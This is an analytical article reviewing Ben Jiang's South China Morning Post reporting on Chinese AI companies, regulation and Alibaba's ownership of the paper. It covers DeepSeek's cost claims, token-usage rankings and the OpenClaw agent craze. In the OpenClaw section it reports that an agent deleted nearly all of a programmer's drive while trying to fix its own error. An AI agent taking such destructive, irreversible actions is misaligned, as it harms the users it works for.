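# Ben Jiang's reporting on Chinese AI for the South China Morning Post

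## Who Ben Jiang is and how his reports are made

Ben Jiang is a technology reporter for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. He works from Beijing and mostly covers Chinese artificial intelligence companies, the rules they work under, the chips they need and their rivalry with American firms.

The South China Morning Post's *Ben Jiang*, the feed that lists his reports, gives his focus as emerging start-ups and mentions earlier work for KrAsia and TechNode, two English-language outlets on Asian technology. He was writing for TechNode by January 2014, when he published an infographic on Chinese technology in 2013 (Jiang, 2014). Start-ups are only part of what he covers now, as Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and JD.com appear in his headlines as often as young companies do.

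Most of the AI in Jiang's reports is built on large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, which are trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so that anyone can download and run the models. These are called open-weight models, though SCMP usually calls them open-source. LLMs read and write text in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. Companies price their models by the token, and Jiang often uses token counts to gauge demand.

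### The newspaper and its owner

The South China Morning Post first appeared in 1903. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp later bought it, and businessman Robert Kuok's Kerry Group then became its largest shareholder, according to the newspaper's *Our Company*. It has more than 650 staff, most of them in Hong Kong, and its *Corporate Overview* calls it the most trusted paper in the city.

The Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba agreed to buy the South China Morning Post in December 2015. The newspaper reported that the sale became formal on 5 April 2016, and a new company, SCMP Publishers Limited, took over the newspaper, its website and its magazines. According to GXpress' *Alibaba chair Tsai names Tam as SCMP publisher* (2025), Alibaba was still the owner in October 2025, and Joe Tsai chaired both companies. This ownership ties Jiang closely to the industry he covers, because Alibaba makes the Qwen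 models, sells cloud computing and competes with much of that industry.

Tsai promised in 2015 that newsroom editors, not the boardroom, would decide on coverage, according to *Alibaba To Buy the South China Morning Post* (2015), a Reuters story published by Fortune. In ChinaFile's *R.I.P. SCMP?* (2015), Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian and David Wertime wrote that Tsai's letter to readers had only heightened fears for Hong Kong's free press. ChinaFile's *Can an Alibaba ‘Morning Post’ Aid China’s Image Overseas?* (2015) asked whether Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, would support fair coverage of his own business as well as of China, a question that bears more directly on technology reporting.

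Later criticism was mainly about politics. Fortune (2022) reported that critics accused the paper's executives of instilling a bias towards the governments in Hong Kong and Beijing. Chow Chung-yan, then executive editor, replied that SCMP held "the middle ground". But the paper's owner, Alibaba, and the Chinese government do not always want the same thing. After Ma fell out of favour with Beijing in 2020, rumours spread that the government might force Alibaba to sell the paper. SCMP denied that it was for sale.

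South China Morning Post's *Our people* now lists Chow as editor-in-chief. He got the post in an October 2025 reshuffle that also made his predecessor, Tammy Tam, the paper's first publisher, in charge of both editorial and business, according to *SCMP names Tammy Tam as publisher in structural revamp* (Carmona, 2025). GXpress reported Tsai as saying that "alignment of editorial and business strategy" would be crucial to the paper's finances. That alignment is in tension with the 2015 promise. It does not break the promise, since Tam had run the newsroom herself and even an independent newspaper has to earn money, but one executive now answers for both sides under a chairman who also chairs Alibaba.

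### Fifty reports

The South China Morning Post feed holds 50 of Jiang's reports, dated 27 January to 16 April 2026, which make up the 50-report sample. That is more than four reports a week. Forty carry only his byline, and he shares the other ten with colleagues, most often Ann Cao. Eight are about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions), and six of those came out within six days in March.

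The feed carries a headline and an opening for each report, so the sorting below rests on those. Each report goes into one group, according to what the headline and opening are mainly about. Three tie-breaks settle most of the hard cases:

- Earnings, share-price moves after earnings, and dividends count as company results, whatever the company makes.
- Other news about chips counts as chips, even where a politician is speaking or the news is a security flaw.
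- A failure, a leak or a warning about risk counts as safety and security, even where a state agency gave the warning.

Government policy takes in any government, and includes regulators' rules and fines.

| Main subject | Reports | Of these, about OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| AI models and apps | 21 | 5 |
| Government policy | 8 | 1 |
| Company results | 7 | 0 |
| Safety and security | 5 | 2 |
| Chips | 4 | 0 |
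| Other | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 8 |

Someone else could group a few of these reports differently. Two of the results reports are about chip designers, and counting them under chips would raise that group to six. The safety group combines reports on a robotaxi breakdown, a chatbot outage and a leak of Anthropic's source code with two on OpenClaw's dangers. "Other" contains a profile of a maker of robot hands, JD.com's grocery subsidies, an interview with a scholar, a piece on stock markets and one on Chinese gains from American data centres. However these are grouped, product news about models and apps is by far the largest part of his work.

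The sample also allows a rough check on whether Jiang favours Alibaba, the newspaper's owner. Alibaba appears in the headline or opening of ten reports, including six headlines. Three of those headlines are about an Alibaba product passing a rival or a milestone. But Jiang's reports on the start-ups StepFun, MiniMax and Moonshot AI have equally favourable headlines, so there is no clear sign of special treatment. None of the ten openings mentions the ownership, though a disclosure may follow further down. The newspaper does not hide the fact, and named Alibaba as its owner in its own 2022 story about a new chief executive.

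### Where the facts come from

Jiang usually starts with company statements. Alibaba supplied the figure of 120 million orders placed through its Qwen app in six days, and StepFun claimed that its small model could match larger ones. He takes financial information from stock exchange filings and earnings reports. Analysts, consultants and lawyers explain what the news means. In a report on Apple's accidental release of its AI features in China, for example, a Shanghai lawyer set out which rules the company might have broken. Jiang gets government news from official notices and state events such as the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, where a vice-premier spoke in March.

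Jiang relies on unnamed insiders less often. Only one opening in the sample does so, in a 2 February report on forthcoming models from Zhipu AI and MiniMax. On 10 May 2026, in a report listed in the South China Morning Post's *AI* feed, he cited one unnamed source as saying that Alibaba was about to bring chat-style shopping to its online stores. Alibaba owns the newspaper, so readers cannot tell whether the information was leaked or the company chose to release it.

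He also checks things for himself, with mixed results. He cited several answers from DeepSeek's own chatbot to confirm that its model could now take in over 1 million tokens of text at once, up from 128,000. Chatbots often describe themselves wrongly, so repeating the question adds little. The programmer Guo Cancan, who lost years of personal data when OpenClaw deleted most of a drive on his computer, is a much better witness.

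### BaiduWiki: an archive and a deleted post

On 12 February 2026 Jiang reported that the search company Baidu had launched BaiduWiki, a rival to Wikipedia in English, Spanish, French, Russian and Japanese. The report is short but draws on many kinds of source. Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, reprinted it with credit to SCMP.

Jiang dated the launch to Monday 9 February using the Wayback Machine, which stores copies of web pages. He took the site's size, 1 million entries translated with the help of AI agents, from a post on Baidu's official X account that had since disappeared. He learned of a "global search" feature in the company's chatbot from a Baidu statement, and found a hint of where Baidu might extend it in the state-backed Shanghai Securities News. He relied on Zhang Yi of the consultancy iiMedia for interpretation and ended the report with Zhang's comments.

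The date is uncertain because the page may have existed before the archived copy was made. According to the Wikipedia entry *BaiduWiki*, Baidu launched the site on 30 January, and on 9 February it only added a link from Baidu Baike, its Chinese encyclopaedia. The January date is also uncertain, since the references for it include Jiang's own report, which gives a different date. Jiang also wrote that Baidu started Baidu Baike in 2008, which looks like a simple mistake, since the South China Morning Post's *Baidu closes Wikipedia-like app as focus shifts to generative AI service* gives the year as 2006.

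The report's omissions matter more than either date. The Chinese government has blocked every edition of Wikipedia since 2019, and Baidu translated its new site from an encyclopaedia that operates under Chinese censorship. A reader might well wonder how such a site treats Tibet or Tiananmen. In the text Hiru News reprinted, Jiang mentions neither the block nor the question of neutrality. He opens by attributing to "analysts" the view that Baidu was seeking global opportunities, but the only analyst he quotes is Zhang, who talks about business.

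### XtalPi: one filing, several possible headlines

The second example is based on a single public document. XtalPi, a Shenzhen company that uses AI and robots to search for new drugs, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 3 March 2026 that it expected its first annual profit. Jiang reported this the same day. His headline linked the profit to a 193 per cent jump in revenue, and his first sentence attributed it to strong revenue growth.

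His numbers match the filing. The company did expect a profit of at least 100 million yuan for 2025, after a loss of about 1,515 million the year before, and revenue of at least 780 million yuan, up from 266 million. The cause is where the opening misleads. In XtalPi's *Positive Profit Alert* the company gave three reasons for the turnaround:

1. Higher revenue had helped to narrow the loss from its core businesses, which were therefore still losing money.
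2. Gains in the value of its financial investments had risen from 25 million yuan to at least 500 million.
3. A loss of 875 million yuan in 2024 would not recur. It came from a change in the value of preferred shares, which had turned into ordinary shares when the company listed.

Most of these figures are minimums, so the sums are approximate. The swing from loss to profit is about 1,615 million yuan, and the second and third items account for about 1,350 million of it, or 84 per cent. Revenue growth helped, but without the investment gains, XtalPi's expected profit of 100 million yuan would be a loss of around 400 million.

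Other outlets read the same filing differently. The Bamboo Works said that financial gains had led the turnaround, and *XtalPi forecasts first annual profit*, a two-sentence item from Jiang's former employer KrASIA, also mentioned them. Jiang may have mentioned them lower down, since his third paragraph turned to XtalPi's own explanation. He probably emphasized revenue because the company had listed it first.

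### A frame is not an opinion

Jiang does not say what he thinks of Baidu or XtalPi in either report. He appears to have published no opinion pieces, and the judgements in his news reports are those of the people he quotes, such as Zhang Yi's view that Baidu has a route to international growth.

The framing of a report consists of what comes first, whom the reporter quotes and which larger story he places the event in. It can be studied from the text, whatever Jiang privately believes. He frames the XtalPi report around growth and the BaiduWiki report around business expansion. The framing is not his alone, because editors at most newspapers write the headlines and often rework the openings, and he had co-authors on a fifth of the sample.

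Competition is a recurring theme across the sample. Seventeen of the 50 headlines use "race", "battle", "fight", "rival" or "rivalry" to describe it. Only four of these name the United States or an American company as the other side. Many of the rest are about Chinese companies competing with each other over shopping apps, video tools and grocery deliveries.

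## Reports on DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of High-Flyer Quant, a hedge fund that trades with computer models. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund, set up DeepSeek in 2023 and still runs it. Jiang profiled the company in early January 2025, a few weeks before it shook American stock markets, and has written about it repeatedly since.

### The US$5.58 million model

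*Meet DeepSeek* (Jiang and Perez, 2025) opens with an American endorsement. Jim Fan, a senior research scientist at the chip designer Nvidia, had called DeepSeek "the biggest dark horse" among open-source models in a New Year's Day post on X. DeepSeek had released its V3 model the week before. Fan knew the field and did not work for DeepSeek, but his post was praise rather than a test of the model.

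Jiang and Perez then reported that V3 had 671 billion parameters, or weights, and that training it took around two months and cost US$5.58 million. They stated the cost as fact and wrote that DeepSeek had built V3 at a fraction of the "capital outlay" of other technology companies.

The cost comes from DeepSeek itself. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's researchers counted the hours for which their Nvidia H800 chips had run and multiplied them by an assumed rent of US$2 an hour:

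| Stage of training | Chip hours | Cost at US$2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | US$5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | US$0.238 million |
| Tuning the model's answers | 5,000 | US$0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | US$5.576 million |

Jiang and Perez rounded the total correctly. Their figure of two months is also about right, because DeepSeek had 2,048 of these chips, which would need about 54 days for the main training.

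The researchers also wrote that the total left out earlier research and "ablation experiments", in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes. The total is only the hours of chip use multiplied by a rental rate, so it excludes salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from R1, another DeepSeek model, whose development cost is not included.

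US$5.58 million is roughly what it would cost to rent the machines and repeat the final training run. DeepSeek spent more than that to create V3, but did not say how much. The profile's opening paragraphs leave out the exclusions, which DeepSeek had stated openly. The omission matters most in the comparison with other companies' capital spending, which normally includes chips and the buildings that house them, while DeepSeek's figure covers only the rent for one successful run.

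The claim that V3 needed much less computing than its American rivals is better supported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). That is eleven times as many as V3. Some people have doubted DeepSeek's count, but the formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), which use a model's size and the amount of training data, predict about 2.5 million hours for V3. They also give a cost of only US$2.9 million because they assume cheaper computing, so the figure for hours is much more reliable than the figure for cost.

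### The crash and the long wait

The next major article, *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*, by Jiang, Cao and two colleagues, opened with a story about Liang. In 2022 he had reportedly given 138 million yuan to charity under the name "an ordinary little pig", while his fund faced growing pressure from regulators. The fund had also denied causing a fall in Chinese shares that January. The reporters wrote that Liang's other company, DeepSeek, did cause a market fall on 27 January 2025, when American technology shares lost nearly US$1 trillion in value, including US$600 billion at Nvidia.

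They named DeepSeek's R1 as the catalyst. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to the article, R1 and V3 rivalled OpenAI's models "at a fraction of the cost", which cast doubt on the high prices of American AI and chip shares. Cost had been a detail in the January profile, but this explanation depended entirely on it, so the failure to say what the US$5.58 million figure excluded mattered more. Investors who took that figure for the full price of a leading model had more reason to sell than DeepSeek's own paper gave them.

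After that, much of Jiang's DeepSeek coverage was about a model the company had not yet released. Between August 2025 and February 2026, at least five of his reports raised the question of what DeepSeek would release next, and when, in the headline or opening. Three of them came within eight days in August, according to the South China Morning Post's feed on Liang. On 14 August Jiang asked where the next model was. On 20 August he reported that DeepSeek had removed R1's name from its chatbot. The next day he suggested that the company might never release R2, the expected successor, because its updated V3.1 model could already switch reasoning on and off.

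That was a good inference from little evidence, since DeepSeek's next big release was V4, not R2. He was less careful with a technical detail on 20 August, when he reported that V3.1 had increased the amount of text the model could take in to 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek's researchers had already trained the original V3 to handle that much in 2024, so at most the company had raised a limit in its own service.

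By January 2026 Jiang was writing that DeepSeek "continues to keep the world guessing". The report covered the company's new technical papers, which were real news, but its headline began with the company's silence. DeepSeek finally released V4 on 24 April. According to Trivium China's *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026), it clearly lagged behind the leading American models and did not obviously beat the best Chinese ones. The months of speculation had probably made that harder to foresee. Each small update had been taken as a sign of something bigger, while the analysts Jiang quoted could only guess.

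Jiang had firmer material for his report on the outage of 29 and 30 March. DeepSeek's chatbot went down on Sunday evening, and his story was out before noon on Monday. He used complaints from users and the company's published maintenance records, which showed fixes between 1am and 9am. The opening put the number affected at "hundreds of millions", but the headline's "millions" was safer. The larger figure sounds like DeepSeek's entire user base, and far fewer people would have tried to use the chatbot on a Sunday night.

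Jiang shares this beat with his colleague Vincent Chow, who wrote at least as many of the DeepSeek stories in the newspaper's feed on Liang, including those on the risks DeepSeek had found in its own models.

### DeepSeek takes outside money

On 18 June 2026, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, written with Wency Chen in Shanghai, that DeepSeek had closed its first round of outside funding. The company raised about 50 billion yuan at a valuation of about 400 billion yuan (US$59.2 billion). Liang himself put in around 20 billion yuan.

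Unlike the earlier reports, this one depends on unnamed sources. One gave the size of the round and the valuation. Another described an online meeting in May at which Liang told investors that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent. The reporters gave no source for Liang's 20 billion yuan, the figure that mattered most to their argument.

They emphasise Liang's control, arguing that by leading the round he would continue to steer the company. By their own figures, though, his leading the round seems less important to that control. The new money, 50 billion yuan in a company worth 400 billion, buys 12.5 per cent. Outsiders would have held all of that if Liang had invested nothing, and they hold about 7.5 per cent with his contribution. Neither share would normally threaten a founder with a large stake, though investors can also negotiate special voting rights. The size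 of his investment may reflect his confidence in DeepSeek, or how little outside money he wanted, more than a need to protect his control.

DeepSeek's release of V4 in April drove the shares of MiniMax and Zhipu AI down by more than 9 per cent, Fortune (2026) reported. Two months later, investors still valued Zhipu at US$95 billion, 1.6 times as much as DeepSeek. Moonshot AI was worth US$30 billion and MiniMax US$17.7 billion.

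### The race before Lunar New Year

Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot were already prominent in Jiang's reports in February 2026, when Chinese developers hurried to release models before Lunar New Year. On 2 February he cited unnamed sources as saying that Zhipu and MiniMax would be the next to release models. According to *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*, The Decoder's summary of his newspaper's report, Zhipu was working on GLM-5 and MiniMax on M2.2, and both planned to release them within two weeks.

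The sources were nearly right. Zhipu released GLM-5 on time, and it ranked first among open-source models on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis, according to The Star's *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China's AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026). MiniMax also released a model at about that time, but it was M2.5, not M2.2. These reports were more accurate than the DeepSeek speculation, probably because Jiang relied on people who knew the companies' plans.

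His report on StepFun, a smaller developer in Shanghai, came a day later and had a different weakness. Jiang's opening attributed to StepFun the claim that its Step 3.5 Flash model rivalled larger systems from DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the headline dropped the attribution and used the word "outshine". Readers who saw only the headline would have mistaken the company's marketing claim for a test result. The "compact" model had about 196 billion parameters, so it was small only compared with those larger systems.

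### Did Chinese models top global use?

On 25 February Jiang reported that Chinese open-source models, led by MiniMax's and Moonshot's, had "topped global token usage" and ended a year of American dominance. His source was OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to hundreds of competing models through one interface.

The ranking was right. In the week of 16 to 22 February, developers on OpenRouter used 5.16 trillion tokens on Chinese models and 2.7 trillion on American ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese AI Model Usage Surpasses US*. Four of the top five models were Chinese. But the word "global" is hard to defend. OpenRouter's users come from many countries, with nearly half apparently from the United States, but they are mostly developers who want to switch between models. The data exclude people who use ChatGPT on a phone and companies that buy directly from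 OpenAI or Anthropic.

OpenRouter is also small. Dataconomy put its total traffic at about 12.1 trillion tokens a week. In March, China's National Data Administration said the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day (Fortune, 2026), which is about 80 times OpenRouter's worldwide traffic. At that rate, China would process the 5.16 trillion tokens behind the headline in less than an hour.

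Counting tokens also favours cheap models. Dataconomy listed MiniMax's M2.5 at US$1.10 per million tokens of output and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at US$25. A ranking by spending could easily have put the American companies ahead in the same week. Agents also use many tokens, and Jiang had reported on 3 February that OpenClaw was offering Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for free. If some of that use went through OpenRouter, part of the demand was for a model that users didn't have to pay for.

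Jiang named OpenRouter in his first sentence and tied the demand to "its site" in the next, so he had the material for a more modest claim. KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage* made that claim in two sentences by describing the end of American dominance "on the platform".

The trend he had spotted was real, though, and it lasted. In July, Chinese models held all five top places on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). There was evidence beyond OpenRouter too. According to another Fortune article (2026), the coding start-up Cursor had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi, and Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more staff to Chinese models. These examples support the claim that Western companies were adopting Chinese models, but they are not enough to establish global leadership.

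### Eight billion yuan of freebies

While MiniMax and Moonshot were winning over developers, the largest companies, Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, spent an estimated 8 billion yuan (US$1.1 billion) promoting their AI assistants to ordinary users over the holiday. Mia Nurmamat and Jiang reported the estimate, from the bank Morgan Stanley, on 3 March under a headline about whether the users would stay.

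Jiang's earlier reports had been less sceptical. On 6 February he reported that free bubble tea had lifted Alibaba's Qwen app from tenth place to the top of Apple's Chinese app store, past Tencent's Yuanbao. Within nine hours people had placed more than 10 million free orders with vouchers worth up to 25 yuan. On 12 February he reported that orders had reached 120 million in six days and wrote that this signalled "growing acceptance of AI-powered shopping".

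Gulf Times reported that Alibaba had spent 3 billion yuan on the coupons that produced those 120 million orders. That is 25 yuan an order, exactly the maximum value of one voucher. The match may be partly luck, because both numbers are rounded and some of the money may have gone elsewhere. Still, it suggests that Alibaba paid for most of what people bought. The orders show that people will use a chatbot to get free tea, but they are little evidence of whether people would shop that way with their own money.

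Alibaba's rivals ran similar promotions. Tencent's Yuanbao gave away 1 billion yuan in cash gifts, and ByteDance's Doubao offered prizes of up to 8,888 yuan, according to The Information. Jiang did not hide the subsidies, as the opening of his 12 February report placed Qwen's orders within a "multibillion-yuan holiday campaign". But he gave the number of orders without saying how much they had cost Alibaba.

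### HappyHorse and the newspaper's owner

In April an anonymous video model called HappyHorse topped the rankings. Alibaba confirmed on 10 April that it was the developer, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils HappyHorse After AI Model Tops Video Rankings Under Alias* (2026). In a report the same day, Jiang called the model the world's top-ranked AI video tool "based on an evaluation by a benchmark site", ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, and said it was still in internal testing.

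This was mostly accurate. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, HappyHorse led three of four categories on Artificial Analysis. Seedance led the fourth, which covers turning a picture into a video with sound, by 1,182 points to 1,168. A 14-point gap in these Elo ratings means the higher-rated model should win about 52 per cent of direct comparisons. A separate leaderboard marked both models' results as preliminary.

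Speculation that Alibaba was behind HappyHorse had already pushed the company's shares up by as much as 8 per cent, according to The Star's *Alibaba claims viral happy horse AI model in latest breakthrough* (2026). Alibaba, which owns the South China Morning Post, thus had a large financial stake in this ranking. The Star also reported that Alibaba's earlier video models had peaked some 20 places lower, which made the achievement look more surprising and the company's past record look worse.

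The 50-report sample allows a comparison of Alibaba with two of its established rivals in AI, Baidu and Tencent:

| Company | Reports naming it in the headline or opening | Headlines naming it | Of these, with bad news for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Baidu | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tencent | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Baidu's bad news was a robotaxi breakdown and a "sluggish" quarter, and Tencent's was losing first place to Qwen. The lack of bad news about Alibaba is interesting, but the numbers are small and there is an innocent explanation. Bad news about companies often comes from their results, and none of Jiang's reports in the sample covers Alibaba's results. He did cover results at JD.com and Meituan, which were fighting Alibaba over food delivery. The openings of those reports give a quarterly loss of 2.7 billion yuan for JD.com and an adjusted loss of 15 billion yuan for Meituan,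 but no figure for what the fight cost Alibaba.

On 27 January DeepSeek released a new model for reading text in images, and the headline on Jiang's report was that DeepSeek had used Alibaba's technology. That technology was a small, freely available Qwen model that replaced one component. DeepSeek's paper supported the claim, but the headline gave Alibaba a large part in another company's news, and a different newspaper might well have led with what the new model could do.

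None of the ten openings mentions that Alibaba owns the newspaper, though saying so would take very little space. In a March opinion piece for the newspaper, Ke Meng mentioned Alibaba in her second line and added in brackets that it "owns the South China Morning Post". A note at the end of a news report would be better than nothing, but many readers would never reach it. The newspaper does publish less flattering news about its owner. On 2 April Chow reported there that Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu were keeping some of their newest models closed to earn more from them. The evidence therefore suggests an uneven selection of stories under Jiang's name, which may be due to his editors, rather than false reporting in Alibaba's favour.

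### Where the companies stand

Jiang continued to cover these companies after the sample ended. In May he reported on Alibaba's shopping plans, and in June on DeepSeek's funding. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, his colleagues wrote the newspaper's main reports on it.

By August 2026, Chinese models accounted for more than 60 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). The top rankings changed quickly, and Xiaomi and Tencent were by then competing for places that MiniMax and Moonshot had held in February. DeepSeek remained near the top of the platform but had lost ground in China. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* noted that ByteDance's Doubao had become the most downloaded chatbot there between V3 and V4.

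## Reports on AI rules and safety in China

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must assess the security of its chatbot and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the chatbot to the public in mainland China. Formally, this duty covers services that could sway public opinion, which in practice means almost any public chatbot. The procedure is officially a filing but works more like a licence, because companies wait for the CAC to accept the filing before they launch. The measures also require answers to uphold "core socialist values" and not incite subversion, and they make the company responsible for whatever its model produces.

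The CAC has since added to these rules. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and in May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines on AI agents. China still has no general AI law, although a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that the government was speeding up its research into one. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, an Eco-Business opinion piece, describes the existing rules as an extensive framework. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks.

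### Did 600 million people use approved models?

In the summer of 2024, Jiang's *More than 600 million on mainland now use LLMs amid rapid growth* reported that over 600 million people in mainland China were using government-approved LLMs. Jiang clearly attributed the figure to Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, who gave it in an interview with the state news agency Xinhua. He also quoted Zhuang's statement that generative AI was "forcefully driving economic and societal growth" and noted that Zhuang had not elaborated.

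The number is too high to be a count of people, because it would be about 43 per cent of the population less than a year after the CAC had cleared the first public chatbots. The China Internet Network Information Center, the state body that surveys internet use, estimated that about 230 million people had used generative AI by June 2024. Its estimate for June 2025 was 515 million, still below the figure in Jiang's headline. Zhuang was probably counting registered accounts, which would count someone with accounts on three chatbots three times. Jiang could not have used the 2024 survey estimate, which came out some months after his report. But the regulator approves the models and has an interest in showing that people use them, which was reason enough for him to ask what it had counted.

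Jiang also wrote that regulators had approved 188 models, an average of more than one a day for the past six months. But that total includes approvals from before those six months. By his own account, 14 dated from January, and regulators had approved others in 2023. That leaves at most 174 approvals in about 182 days, a rate that is still fast but below one a day.

### OpenClaw: a week in March

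The filing system suits companies that run chatbots on their own servers, but it fits OpenClaw badly because anyone can download the agent, install it on a computer and connect it to a model of their choice. The agent can then organise emails, draft reports and change files. Chinese users called running it "raising a lobster", after its red lobster logo.

On Friday 6 March 2026, nearly 1,000 people lined up outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have OpenClaw installed. Jiang wrote that the crowd included amateur developers, retired space engineers, housewives and students. In the Fortune article *‘Raise a lobster’*, Gordon (2026) called OpenClaw the latest craze transforming China's AI sector. The mix of people in the queue mattered for safety because someone who needs help to install an agent is unlikely to know how to limit what it can do.

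The next day the AI and robotics agency of Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, published draft measures to support OpenClaw projects. Jiang reported subsidies of up to 2 million yuan, under a headline that also mentioned "security questions". Other outlets gave a larger sum; The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* mentioned subsidies and financing of up to 10 million yuan. Both figures are right. In the Longgang Government's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'*, Jiang's 2 million is the largest subsidy a company can receive for contributing key code to leading international AI communities, while the 10 million is an equity investment, for which the investor gets a share of the business. The district also offered solo start-ups three months of free computing power and a 30 per cent discount on their use of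 models, up to 1 million yuan a year. The draft was open for comment until 6 April.

On Tuesday 10 March China's cybersecurity agency issued its second warning about OpenClaw, saying that improper installation and use of the agent had already led to severe security risks. Jiang contrasted the warning with the behaviour of the big cloud companies, which were advertising how easy OpenClaw was to deploy. Liao and Chen (2026), in *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, explained that the agent can operate a whole computer and has weak default security settings, so an attacker who gets into it can easily take control of everything else. Tencent launched its own OpenClaw-based assistant, QClaw, on the same day as the warning, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenClaw* topic feed.

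Two days later, Cao and Jiang reported in *China’s OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent* that social media platforms were "flooded" with paid offers to remove it. Their evidence was weaker than "flooded" suggests. The phrase "uninstall OpenClaw" was trending on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, but a search term can also trend because people find it funny. One seller in Shanghai charged 299 yuan and had completed more than ten transactions, and sellers in other big cities offered similar services. Ten sales at that price come to about 3,000 yuan, which is small compared with a national craze.

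The more important news, lower in that report, was that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry, had begun to develop standards for "Claw" agents. It wanted users to be able to manage an agent's permissions and see how the agent carried out a task. Standards are a more useful response than a warning because they put some of the burden on the companies that sell these products, not only on the people who install them.

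On 13 March Jiang published two more reports. In the first, written with Wency Chen, sellers said that Apple's small Mac Mini computer was running out across China, and one Beijing seller was adding at least 500 yuan to the price of the basic model. Buyers wanted a machine that could run OpenClaw safely. A separate computer with no personal files or passwords on it limits the damage the agent can do, so the warnings may have led some people to buy another machine rather than avoid OpenClaw.

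The second was the story of Guo Cancan, the programmer who lost years of data. Guo had been trying out OpenClaw over the Chinese New Year holiday, and when he tried to fix an error it had made, the agent deleted nearly everything on his D: drive. The cybersecurity agency's technical concern was that outsiders could take over an agent with too much access, but no attacker was involved in Guo's case, and the agent did the damage while working for him. Narrower permissions or a backup would have helped him.

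Guo's accident also happened about two weeks before the queue in Shenzhen, although Jiang reported it a week after the queue. There were already victims when the crowd formed, but someone following the news would have read about the excitement first.

### Weighing the craze against the danger

Most of Jiang's March headlines on OpenClaw place one development in front and another behind it, joined by a word such as "as" or "amid":

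| Date | What the headline puts first | What it sets beside this |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | China rushes to "raise a lobster" | Nothing |
| 9 March | Local governments offer subsidies | Lingering security questions |
| 10 March | A second official warning | An adoption frenzy |
| 12 March | Users paid to install the agent | They now pay to remove it |
| 13 March | Mac Minis sell out | OpenClaw fever |
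| 13 March | OpenClaw mania | Security fears and enthusiasm |
| 27 March | A boom in token use | Growth in Chinese AI |

This is a fair way to cover a fast-moving story. Even the first report, whose headline doesn't suggest any danger, mentions privacy concerns in its opening sentence. But linking two developments with "as" or "amid" doesn't show how large either one is. A thousand people in a queue, a dozen removals and one wiped drive are anecdotes, and the headlines and openings include no estimate of how many OpenClaw users were harmed.

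Other coverage soon made the conflict in the 9 March report explicit. On 12 March Phoebe Zhang, in the South China Morning Post, cited analysts who saw a divide between local governments eager for growth and central authorities worried about safety. But the central government wanted agents too, so the divide was less clear than that. The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China's AI Commitment* (2026) described a government trying to lead the move from chatbots to agents while protecting consumers from the results. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at MATS Research, called OpenClaw "a test case" of how well regulators could balance control with competitiveness. The article also mentioned a growing number of "lobster victims", one of whom had decided never to allow AI on his work computer again.

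The newspaper argued in an editorial on 16 March that China must manage the risks of agents "without stifling innovation". Jiang offered no such conclusion. A week later, Tencent let WeChat's more than 1 billion users control OpenClaw from inside the app, and by 27 March Jiang's coverage was again emphasising growth.

That day's report relied on sources with a commercial interest. Xia Lixue, who runs the computing company Infinigence, told a state-backed conference that token use on his platform had doubled every two weeks since late January and had grown roughly tenfold. These claims are not quite consistent, because doubling every two weeks for that long would have multiplied use by 15 to 20. Tenfold growth in two months is still extraordinary. Jiang presented the growth as a boost to Chinese AI development. The headline and opening contain nothing about security, although the report on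 Guo had appeared only two weeks earlier.

### Two failures on one day

On Tuesday 31 March Apple briefly switched on Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, for users in mainland China. Regulators had not approved it, and Apple quickly withdrew it. Jiang reported the same day that the company might face penalties. His authority was You Yunting, a Shanghai lawyer, who said the release could have broken rules on three subjects:

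- security assessments of AI services
- the filing of algorithms
- the protection of data

The first two make up the CAC procedure that every public chatbot has to complete, and the third falls under separate data laws. You's account explains the system well because it shows that a company can be at risk simply by launching before it finishes the paperwork, even if no one is harmed. That did not mean regulators would act, and the headline's "regulatory backlash" was one lawyer's forecast, made within hours of the event.

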